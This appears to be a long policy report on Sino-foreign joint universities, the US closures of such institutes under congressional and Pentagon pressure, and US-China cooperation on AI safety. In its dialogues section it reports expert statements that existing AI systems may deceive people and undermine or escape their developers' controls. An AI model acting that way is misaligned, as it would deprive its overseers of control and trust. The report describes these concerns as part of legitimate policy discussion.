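The flow of students and researchers was already changing before the latest visa rules. Chinese students have faced restrictions and long delays in getting American visas since 2018, and Sheehan and Zhuang think that more of the best now stay in China. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the researchers sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022. Ambitious graduates now have many chances to do leading AI research in China, where they had few ten years ago.

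American policy then changed several times. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". By August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, though officials later exempted people who change status inside the country, as most new graduates do. The formal rules are therefore milder for joint-institute graduates than the headlines suggested, but a family choosing a master's course has to guess what the rules will be in two years.

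The effect on joint institutes has been modest so far. At NYU Shanghai, 69.5 per cent of the class of 2024 were in the United States after graduating, compared with 63 per cent of the class of 2025. The share in mainland China stayed at 12 per cent, so a larger share went to other countries. More graduates are also going straight to work. At the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, the share rose from 4.7 per cent in 2023, according to its *2022-2023 就业质量年度报告*, to 5.9 per cent in 2024 and 7.5 per cent in 2025. At Duke Kunshan University, it rose from about 8 per cent of all graduates with settled plans in 2024 to nearly 19 per cent in 2025, according to the university's *Class of 2025 moves on to top graduate programs and global careers*. Yet 21 Chinese students from Duke Kunshan's class of 2025 went directly into doctoral programmes, one more than the year before.

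Visas can't explain much of this, because students usually have to answer American graduate schools by mid-April, before the May announcement. The class of 2026 was the first to choose knowing about the whole episode. Duke Kunshan University's *DKU honors 455 graduates at 2026 commencement* (2026) lists Duke, Harvard, Stanford and Tsinghua among the class's destinations, but doesn't give the share of graduates going to each. Foreign enrolment in science and engineering in the United States fell 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from an American federation of biology societies, attributes this mainly to a drop in Indian master's students.

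China has been making it easier for graduates to stay. In 2025 Nottingham Ningbo became the first Sino-foreign joint university allowed to recommend its own students for Chinese graduate schools, and two went to Shanghai Jiao Tong. Since October 2025 China has also offered a "K visa" to young foreign science and technology graduates, even those without a job offer. Ningbo officials gave a German graduate of the university a start-up visa to join a toy manufacturer, according to China Daily's *UNNC bridges global graduates with Ningbo jobs* (2025). The numbers are still small, and nearly three-quarters of Nottingham Ningbo's graduates from outside the mainland left in 2025.

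### AI safety researchers

NYU Shanghai, Duke Kunshan and Nottingham Ningbo list no AI safety organisations among their graduates' employers. The closest match is Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers but also tests models. It hired from NYU Shanghai's class of 2024, but the university does not say for what job.

The absence of AI safety groups from these lists proves little, because the universities choose which employers to name and such groups mostly hire people with a doctorate or several years of engineering experience. A graduate heading into the field would appear in the records only as a doctoral student in computer science, and NYU Shanghai sent graduates to such programmes at NYU and Duke in 2025. The method Johnston and Zegart used on DeepSeek would work better if applied to the main AI safety papers, by looking up where each author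 took a first degree. No such study seems to exist, nor does a well-documented case of an AI safety researcher who started at a joint institute.

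## Why have joint institutes closed since 2024?

American universities have left joint institutes mainly because Congress, and later the Pentagon, threatened their federal research funding. That funding was worth far more to them than the institutes. They left before any court or regulator had found an illegal transfer through the institutes, and some gave up courses that involved no research. Joint institutes with partners from other countries have mostly stayed open.

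### The first departures

Georgia Tech left first. On 6 September 2024, four months after House Republicans wrote to its president about the graphene research in Tianjin, it announced that it would withdraw from its Shenzhen institute. The university said the partnership was untenable because Tianjin University was still on the Entity List. But Tianjin had been on the list since December 2020, and Georgia Tech had kept teaching in Shenzhen for more than three years after that, so the new factor in 2024 was congressional scrutiny.

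That same month, Berkeley told the House committee that it had begun to give up its share of the Tsinghua–Berkeley institute, partly because it could not see what researchers from other institutions were doing there. Any foreign partner in a large research institute could have this problem. Berkeley also said that its own professors there did only research meant for open publication.

The Select Committee wrote to Michigan's president, Santa Ono, on 31 October 2024, soon after prosecutors had charged the five students over Camp Grayling. On 10 January 2025 the university announced that it would end a partnership about 20 years old, and Ono cited national security. By May 2025 four universities had left such partnerships, according to a letter sent to Duke that month by Moolenaar and Walberg, the chairmen of two House committees. By September the total had reached eight.

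The table compares the partners from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025) with the Section 1286 list that the Department of War updated in July 2026.

| American university | Chinese partner | Exit announced | Partner on the Section 1286 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Tianjin University | September 2024 | Yes |
| Berkeley | Tsinghua University | September 2024 | One policy centre only |
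| Michigan | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | January 2025 | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Pittsburgh | Sichuan University | By September 2025 | Yes |
| Illinois (Urbana-Champaign) | Zhejiang University | By September 2025 | No |
| Oakland | Zhengzhou University of Light Industry | By September 2025 | No |
| Detroit Mercy | Hubei University of Technology | By September 2025 | No |
| Eastern Michigan | Beibu Gulf University | By September 2025 | No |

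Half of the Chinese partners are not on the list, and Shanghai Jiao Tong was added to it 18 months after Michigan left their partnership. Eastern Michigan described its engineering partnership as teaching only, with no research or technology transfer. Georgia Tech had said much the same about its Shenzhen institute, but both partnerships still ended.

By October 2025 the committee had added Arizona, Miami, the Florida Institute of Technology and Saint Martin's, a small Catholic university in Washington state. Saint Martin's partner was the North China Institute of Aerospace Engineering, which is not on the Section 1286 list either.

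### Letters, money and state politics

A congressional committee can demand documents, publish what it finds and write conditions into spending bills, but it cannot order a university to close an institute in China. The Select Committee usually sent a public letter to the university's president, then praised the university in a press release if it withdrew.

Leaving was an easy financial choice. Georgia Tech had paid almost nothing towards its Shenzhen institute, and it is one of the largest recipients of Pentagon research money. Even a small chance of losing federal grants outweighed anything the institute could earn. This explains why universities left without waiting for proof, and why their departures are little evidence of whether they believed the accusations.

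Local politics also contributed. Four of the first eight universities are in Michigan, the home state of Moolenaar and Walberg. Moolenaar was also campaigning against a Chinese battery company's plan to build a factory in his district, so links with China were already a political issue for voters there.

Some states have their own rules. Florida passed a law in 2023 barring its public universities from forming partnerships with Chinese institutions unless a state board approves. The law does not explain the departures of Miami and the Florida Institute of Technology, because both are private. In November 2024 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state employees, who include professors at public universities, from travelling to China for work. The University of Houston can therefore hardly send its own teachers to its institute in Dalian, although Chinese law requires foreign partners to send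 some.

Universities that left joint institutes continued to face scrutiny. The U.S. Department of Education opened an investigation of Berkeley's foreign funding reports in April 2025. In July it opened another into Michigan, six months after the university announced its exit, because it considered Michigan's reports "inaccurate and incomplete". In May 2026 Georgia Tech and Arizona were among the universities that received new letters, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Cassidy, Walberg, and Banks Sound Alarm on Chinese Communist Party* (2026). These inquiries mostly concern money and other links with China, so leaving a joint institute could not have settled them.

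### The Pentagon's audit

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 universities to review all their links with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with "rebranded Confucius Institutes". They had until 31 August to list the collaborations, assess how much these exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and report what they had done about them. They also had to end "problematic partnerships". Universities that failed to comply would lose eligibility for future federal research funding, a much larger sum than the Pentagon's own grants.

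The Pentagon did not publish the names, but an official gave them to a DefenseScoop reporter for the article *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*. The list included Harvard, MIT, Duke and NYU, as well as Johns Hopkins, which helped to open the first joint institute in 1986, and Berkeley and Illinois, which had already left theirs. It also included three that do little or no defence research: Drake, Northeastern State University in Oklahoma, and Bryant, which has the accounting degree with the Beijing Institute of Technology. The official did not explain how the Pentagon had chosen the 30, but the presence of such colleges suggests that it looked at who their partners were rather than how much defence research they did.

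The order did not specify what makes a partnership problematic or who would decide, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Pentagon directs Atlanta's Emory University to conduct security audit* (2026). The Association of American Universities, which represents 71 leading research universities, told the newspaper that it was still trying to understand what the Pentagon hoped to gain.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related" actions, an average of fewer than three per university. It declared that the 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their partnerships (Custer 2026, *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success*, Inside Higher Ed). Some of the actions were precautionary, cutting ties with organisations that were not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for acting quickly, including Penn State, the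 University of Southern California and Virginia Tech.

Others soon made the figure sound more dramatic. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) described the 80 actions as 80 ended agreements. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in a video that "80 new propaganda cells" had appeared at the universities under new names, and that the Pentagon had dismantled all of them. He compared them to Confucius Institutes, but the Pentagon's own announcement mostly described something different, partnerships with listed research institutions.

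*The Washington Post* read the reply letters of 17 of the universities. According to Custer's summary of its analysis, many had already planned to end the programmes, or told the Pentagon that the partnerships involved no sensitive technology. Six of the 17 meant to keep at least some of their Chinese ties, so "mitigated" cannot always mean "ended". The other 13 universities may have answered differently, but this evidence suggests that the audit mostly recorded or sped up departures that were already under way.

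Virginia Tech, for example, told the Pentagon that it had decided in 2025 to wind down its big data degree with Xidian University, and had stopped admitting students while letting those already enrolled continue until 2029. After the audit, it moved the end forward to the close of the 2026–27 academic year, according to IANS's *US university fast-tracks closure of joint programme with Chinese institution* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. It was unclear what would happen to the students who had expected two more years. The Pentagon praised Virginia Tech for ending the programme quickly. The university had already decided to close it, but the audit seems to have brought the closure forward by two years.

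In its letter, Virginia Tech also had to explain its joint papers with Shandong University, which was added to the list in July 2026. It said the papers came from earlier work and that active collaboration had stopped in 2019. A search for papers written with listed institutions would still have found them.

### Prevention and proof

The lawmakers argue for prevention because know-how cannot be taken back once a researcher has learned it, so a government that waits for a conviction acts too late. Chinese law and policy also give military bodies linked to the host university a claim on what it learns, whatever the foreign partner intended. Berkeley's admission that it could not see all the research at its own institute strengthens this argument, because a partner cannot report a transfer it cannot see. After the audit order, the House committee called for "real consequences", according to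 *Harvard, MIT among 30 US universities ordered to audit China research ties* (2026) in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's audit order implied wrongdoing without offering evidence (ABC News, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, 2026). She said that the council had helped draw up the first version of the Section 1286 list during Trump's first term, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research with the listed institutions. She worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the partner was listed. That would be unfair to a university that had checked its partner against the list and found nothing.

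The Chinese embassy complained of a "Cold War mentality" and asked for normal academic exchange. This does not answer the lawmakers' argument that normal exchange is itself the danger.

Prevention is a reasonable basis for policy, and export controls already work that way. But licensing officers also consider what an item is and what the recipient could do with it. The audit started with the partner's name, and a rule like that treats an accounting course and a radar laboratory alike if they have the same host. Many of the closures probably prevented very little, because there was little to transfer. The case for closing was strongest for research institutes such as Tsinghua–Berkeley, where the foreign partner had lost oversight of the work.

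### Duke and NYU

Duke and NYU, whose joint universities are the best-known American campuses in China, have stayed so far. Their position differs from Georgia Tech's. Neither Duke's nor NYU's campus has a Chinese partner on the Section 1286 list. NYU Shanghai also has more than 2,000 students, while Georgia Tech had about 300 in Shenzhen. NYU Shanghai's students expect NYU degrees, and letting them all finish before closing would take at least four years.

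In November 2024 Duke seemed to be expanding Duke Kunshan. Duke Kunshan's trustees visited Durham, North Carolina, for the first time since 2018, and Durham and Kunshan became sister cities. The yearly intake was to rise from 500 to 550, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Duke, Durham welcome DKU and Kunshan city officials* (2024). Alec Gallimore, Duke's provost and the chair of Duke Kunshan's board, said Duke was "enormously proud" of the venture.

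Six months later Moolenaar and Walberg urged Duke's president, Vincent Price, to close it. They cited the surveillance cameras and Wuhan University's military links, and complained that Chinese propaganda had exploited visiting American students (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Walberg Call on Duke to Terminate China-Based Campus*, 2025). Duke did not promise any changes, and its spokesperson replied that the university would "further educate Congress about Duke's global education mission", according to *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Duke to End Partnership With Wuhan University* in The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet.

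Duke Kunshan University was still operating normally in 2026. Its *DKU Advisory Board discusses higher education, AI at annual meeting* records that representatives of Duke and 12 of the trustees attended the board's meeting, held alongside graduation. But Duke was on the Pentagon's list in August, and in September the Departments of Education and State opened investigations into the foreign funding of Duke and the University of North Dakota. Erickson (2026) reported this for a local radio station in *University of North Dakota faces investigation*, and Noble (2026) covered the Duke investigation for the conservative site RedState in *Two Universities, One With Ties to China, Face Scrutiny*.

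Duke's support agreement for Duke Kunshan expires in 2028. According to Duke Today's *Duke Welcomes Duke Kunshan University Board of Trustees to Durham* (2024), talks about what follows were due in 2025. Duke could let the agreement lapse without breaking a contract, which would be much easier to defend to students and to Kunshan than a sudden exit.

NYU has said less in public. The House committee named it in September 2025, and the Pentagon included it in the August 2026 audit. Neither NYU nor Duke was among the seven universities the Pentagon praised in October. Their joint universities have no listed parents, so the audit may have found only minor links, such as joint papers by individual professors.

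Two bills from June 2026 would be a much greater threat. Senator Rick Scott and Representatives Elise Stefanik and Josh Gottheimer proposed to deny federal research money to universities with certain branch campuses in adversary countries, including China. According to *Bipartisan US legislation targets Chinese access to sensitive university research*, the bills would also impose a five-year ban on universities that take money from such governments for research in AI and other sensitive fields. Gottheimer is a Democrat, so the idea has some support in both parties. The bills would not require proof that any technology had passed through the campus.

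It is unclear whether a joint university would count as a branch campus. Under Chinese law it is a separate Chinese legal person, and NYU has argued before an American agency that a foreign institution is not allowed to control one. That argument might help NYU here, but most members of Congress will see a campus that carries its name and awards its degrees as a branch. If either bill passed with a definition that covered joint universities, Duke and NYU would have to choose between their Chinese campuses and hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

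### What happened after the Americans left

In the best-documented cases, the foreign university left and the Chinese host kept the institute's assets. The host normally owns the building and employs the permanent staff. The American university can withdraw its name, its degree and its visiting professors.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University kept Michigan's former institute open and renamed it Global College. In 2019, Tsinghua had already made the Berkeley institute part of a larger graduate school that it runs with the city of Shenzhen, so Tsinghua had nothing to rebuild when Berkeley left and kept benefiting from the city's money. The later history of Georgia Tech's site and of the smaller programmes in provincial cities is harder to trace.

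Students have had some protection. China's 2003 regulations require partners who apply to close an institute to submit a plan for its current students, and to put tuition refunds first when dividing the remaining assets. Georgia Tech promised that its students in Shenzhen could finish their degrees, and Michigan made a similar commitment. The students at Xidian may be worse off, because Virginia Tech promised them until 2029 and then shortened the period.

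Students admitted after the exit lose the American degree and an easy route to the American campus. Most of the Michigan institute's earlier graduates went to America, and it is unclear whether these students still will. If they do, the closure will have changed which degree talented engineers get but not where they go. If they stay in China, it will have ended one source of graduate students for American universities and of American training for China.

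### Outside the United States

Other governments have usually acted on particular projects. *The Guardian* reported in September 2022 that Imperial College London would close two research centres funded by Chinese aerospace and defence organisations. The centres were in London, so they were not joint institutes. The British government had reviewed what they wanted to share and refused export licences, whereas no American regulator had done so before Georgia Tech or Michigan left their joint institutes.

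Joint ventures can also fail before they open. In 2018 the University of Groningen abandoned a plan for a campus in the Chinese city of Yantai because its university council would not support it. The critics worried mainly about academic freedom. Staff and students could stop the campus at that stage much more easily than they could have closed one that already had students.

Shenzhen MSU–BIT University remains open, although its Russian and Chinese parent universities are both on the Department of War's list. By the committee's standards, it should be among the most worrying joint institutes in China, because a defence university hosts it and it has a computing faculty. The campaign against joint institutes has not affected the university because the campaign works through American funding, and neither parent depends on American grants.

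The new college of Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanyang Technological University is a more awkward case, because Singapore's universities work closely with American ones. Professors whom Shanghai Jiao Tong employs at the college cannot take part in Pentagon-funded fundamental research, but Nanyang's staff can if they hold no post at the Chinese university. The college may therefore have to choose carefully which university employs its teachers.

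The sector as a whole has kept growing, and even American universities won some new approvals in May 2026. The closures have done little to deny China foreign teaching in engineering and computing, since a Chinese university can usually find another partner. They may have done more to limit transfers of rare skills from particular American laboratories, which other countries cannot easily replace.

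### Did collaboration fall most in sensitive fields?

The share of China's scientific papers with a foreign co-author has fallen less in fields with much dual-use research than in some health fields, although restrictions ought to reduce sensitive research more than harmless research. Caroline Wagner, a science policy scholar at Ohio State University, measured this share field by field in *The Securitization of Science* (2026). It fell in every field she could analyse, by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, materials science and physics, where much research is dual-use, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and a few other health fields.

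The number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose even as their share of China's output fell. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Papers with only Chinese authors grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million over the same period, which leaves about 140,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025.

Wagner argues that researchers put up with extra forms and suspicion when a partner is scientifically valuable, and drop partners who are merely convenient. If she is right, rules that make all cooperation harder will first remove the links that matter least to security. The American closures fit this pattern, since small teaching programmes were easy to give up. But she cautions that her data cannot show what caused the changes, and there are other explanations, such as China's heavy investment in its own health research. Comparing falls in percentage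 points can also mislead, because a five-point fall from 20 per cent is proportionally as steep as a ten-point fall from 40.

Wagner also compared the words used in samples of computer science papers from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. "Jamming" became about half as common in papers with Chinese authors, while its use worldwide rose nearly fivefold. She suggests that authors were choosing less alarming language, but the evidence is mixed. "Drone" and "adversarial" became much more common in the Chinese papers. "Facial recognition" disappeared from them, while "face recognition" fell by about a third both there and worldwide. The later sample included only 5,000 Chinese papers, so changes in rare terms may be due to chance.

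Her study counts co-authors from every country, so the count would not change if a Chinese team replaced an American partner with a German one. Although the abstract describes data up to 2025, the comparison between fields ends in 2022, so it cannot measure the effect of Georgia Tech leaving Shenzhen in 2024 or the Pentagon's audit in 2026.

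## Where do Chinese and foreign researchers work on AI safety together now?

Chinese and foreign AI safety researchers meet mainly at conferences and private dialogues, many of them in Shanghai. Together they have produced mostly joint statements and policy writing, and few experiments. Joint institutes play almost no visible part in this work, although several of their parent universities do.

### Inside the joint institutes

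Duke Kunshan University (DKU) has run a year-long project on AI in coursework, which it called AI academic governance. According to *Designing AI Policies in Higher Education* (2026), from DKU's Center for the Study of Contemporary China, a student named Zihan Chen led the project, which began with a discussion between students and staff in April 2025 and ended with a seminar in April 2026. Lecturers debated when to let students use AI and how to mark an essay that software could have written. They broadly agreed that the university should set common rules on honesty, privacy and copyright and leave the rest to individual teachers. The main speaker, a former chief scientist at Intel's laboratory in China, talked about the skills graduates will need.

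People who work on AI safety usually use "governance" to mean rules for the companies that build powerful systems and agreements between governments. The seminar had little to do with either, or with testing and controlling AI models. Anyone who searched the websites of joint institutes for "AI governance" would therefore overestimate how much safety work they do.

A search for "AI safety" could instead miss relevant computer science that goes by other names, such as robustness or interpretability. One example is the survey of interpretable reinforcement learning that the House committee held against Duke Kunshan. A joint university can have professors doing safety research without having a safety centre or course.

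The joint institutes' parent universities are easier to find in AI safety work than the institutes themselves. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety in China, held a forum in Shanghai in July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024). Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, described ways to steer a model by changing its internal signals, then joined a panel with researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The panellists agreed that current alignment methods cannot ensure that models are safe. A Tianjin University professor spoke on a separate panel about testing.

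At that time Berkeley still shared an institute with Tsinghua, Michigan with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Georgia Tech with Tianjin. None of the speakers in Concordia AI's account represented a joint institute. Two of the three partnerships were about a decade old or older, but it still took a third party to bring the universities' safety researchers together.

Joint research centres that enrol no students have done somewhat more, at least on ethics. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, has co-directed a China–UK research centre on AI ethics and governance with colleagues at Cambridge. In 2020 Zeng and several Cambridge researchers published a paper on what hinders cooperation between cultures in this area. The paper is now six years old, so it is weak evidence that the partnership is still active. It dealt with principles and policy, which did not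 require shared models or laboratories.

### The Chinese research groups

Most of the Chinese safety research that foreigners know about comes from a few large institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. The table draws on Concordia AI's reports and a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), is based on dozens of interviews.

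| Institution | Safety work | Contact with foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk framework, model tests, mathematical checks on code | Scientists signed a 2025 statement with Western experts |
| Tsinghua University | Policy institutes and technical researchers | Workshops with Carnegie and Oxford |
| Peking University | Centre for AI safety and governance | Panels with Berkeley researchers |
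| Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI ethics and safety | Zeng Yi advised the UN and an international safety report |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Safety tests, company commitments | Panels with Singapore's government and an American industry body |

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most to turn general concern into procedures. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the dangers the framework covers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. For each danger, the framework sets a "red line" that developers should not cross and warning signs that come before it. A separate technical report describes tests of 18 advanced models against these red lines and warning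 signs.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the policy behind this work the "45-degree law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, progress should follow the diagonal, so that neither gets far ahead. The rule is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit of measurement.

Chinese AI testing also covers things that Western researchers would not call safety. Singer and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI mainly required companies to check for politically sensitive output. Other Chinese tests resemble foreign ones, such as checking whether a model would help someone make a dangerous chemical. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. A foreign partner who hears that a Chinese model has "passed a safety evaluation" would have to ask what the evaluation tested.

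Companies have taken part through voluntary commitments. Seventeen signed the first version in December 2024, and five more, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, had joined by July 2025. The signatories promise to have safety teams and test their models, and the revised text adds a promise to take part in international dialogue. The organisers have published 43 examples of how companies keep these promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does.

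Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, out of more than 100 smaller forums, and 15 the year before. The bigger change was that in 2025, for the first time, one of the conference's main sessions was explicitly about safety. Concordia AI hosts one of the forums and helped write the Shanghai framework, so it is reporting on work it takes part in.

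### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes after a summit in England in November 2023, and other countries followed. In February 2025, several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the Paris AI summit. The association calls itself the Chinese counterpart of those institutes but works differently.

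The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues think that the network form spared the government from choosing among institutions competing to become China's safety institute. In the months before the launch, rival bodies had appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some claimed on their websites to represent a Chinese institute.

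In practice, the association is centred at Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number and where three of the people most closely tied to it are based. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has publicly warned that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan advises the State Council and leads a Tsinghua institute on the international governance of AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xue has also been dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a Tsinghua master's programme in which about 80 per cent of students come from abroad. The programme is not a joint institute, because only Tsinghua awards the degree, but it brings foreign students closer to China's AI safety establishment than any joint university seems to.

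The association's greatest limitation is that it doesn't test models itself. The British and American institutes work with AI companies to test their new systems for dangerous abilities, while the Chinese association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members run their own tests, so a foreign safety institute that wanted to compare results would have to work with one of those members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

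In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that the association's leaders could credibly claim official support, but that its exact relationship with the government was unclear. The next month, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that the founding institutions had acted with government support. Even with that support, the association has no known power to make a company delay or change a model.

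One member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, would worry American lawmakers because it does work for the military industry, including testing and turning joint military and civilian inventions into products. The center belongs to the industry ministry and has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative help or to speak for industry. By the standards the House committee applied to joint institutes, a university that worked with the association would have a defence-linked partner, even if they only discussed how to keep AI under human control.

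### Scientists' dialogues

The best-known private channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have run since 2023. The fourth took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and produced a statement called the "Shanghai Consensus". Its Western signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun.

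The statement warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. It called for developers to show that their systems are safe, governments to agree on verifiable red lines, and investment in AI that is safe by design. Earlier statements in the series had treated most of these dangers as future risks, but the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls.

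These statements don't commit anyone to anything, and many of the same people sign each one. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, acknowledges that much of it repeats earlier statements. But the meetings give scientists access to officials. Around the time of the dialogue, Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. The official account of that meeting records general remarks about balancing development and safety, so it is impossible to tell whether Hinton changed anyone's mind.

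Some senior Chinese scientists had independently been making similar arguments. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told the Shanghai conference that AI could move beyond human control once it runs its own training. Zheng is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the Chinese parent of Liverpool's joint university in Suzhou.

Track two dialogues, in which experts talk without officially representing their governments, are more private. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the only part of the university covered by the Pentagon's funding ban, has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, one of those think tanks, draws on R. David Edelman's seven years in such a dialogue. Edelman discusses the case for continuing these talks during a rivalry and the two countries'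 shared concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats.

The results of private talks are hard to judge because participants rarely publish them. The clearest evidence comes from a workshop on "early warning and crisis coordination" for advanced AI, which Concordia AI ran with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes during the July 2025 conference. Participants could use what they heard but not say who said it. Fourteen months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The workshop may have contributed to that agreement, but no public record connects the two, and officials in both countries had other reasons to want such a channel.

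At the 2024 forum, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie described a modest aim for all these contacts, "safety in parallel". Technical and policy experts would exchange good practice, and each country would then improve safety at home without waiting for its leaders to sign an agreement. The Shanghai framework looks like a product of this approach, since Concordia AI compares it with the safety frameworks of foreign developers. Similarly, Singer and colleagues report that Chinese experts promoted the association after seeing the British and American institutes. In both cases Chinese institutions took up a foreign idea through meetings and published documents, and did the work themselves.

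### The governments' dialogue

The Biden administration held one round of talks with China on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. Xue Lan and Carnegie president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both said afterwards that the two governments may have expected different things from the talks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The current talks go back to the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Concern had grown in both capitals since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, an AI model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the governments had given few details of the agreed talks. Jeannette Chu, once the senior American export control official in Beijing, argued that the talks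 were still worthwhile because they show Washington what China is doing in AI and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can presumably see the same advantage, which may help keep the talks going but gives each side a reason to say little.

The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that American officials had announced plans for an incident line but the leaders had signed no formal AI agreement.

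The governments announced further measures the next day, 26 September. According to China's account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

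China and the United States planned to take up specific issues in November, according to a source on the Chinese negotiating side quoted in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account itself suggested that the countries could begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side stayed silent. In an interview with the account, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that California could try out cooperation first because Washington might move slowly.

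When a journalist asked if China's dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. An action plan issued at the 2025 Shanghai conference called for safety tests that different countries would recognise, but it named no body to carry this out.

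Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the talks in Shenzhen would cover sharing methods for testing AI and creating a direct line for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the line or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

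Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a firmer result on another American channel, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the public learned of it from an American official's interview, and Bessent did not explain how either country could check that the other was complying.

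Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two countries also still disagreed over chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip controls, including those on renting computing power abroad.

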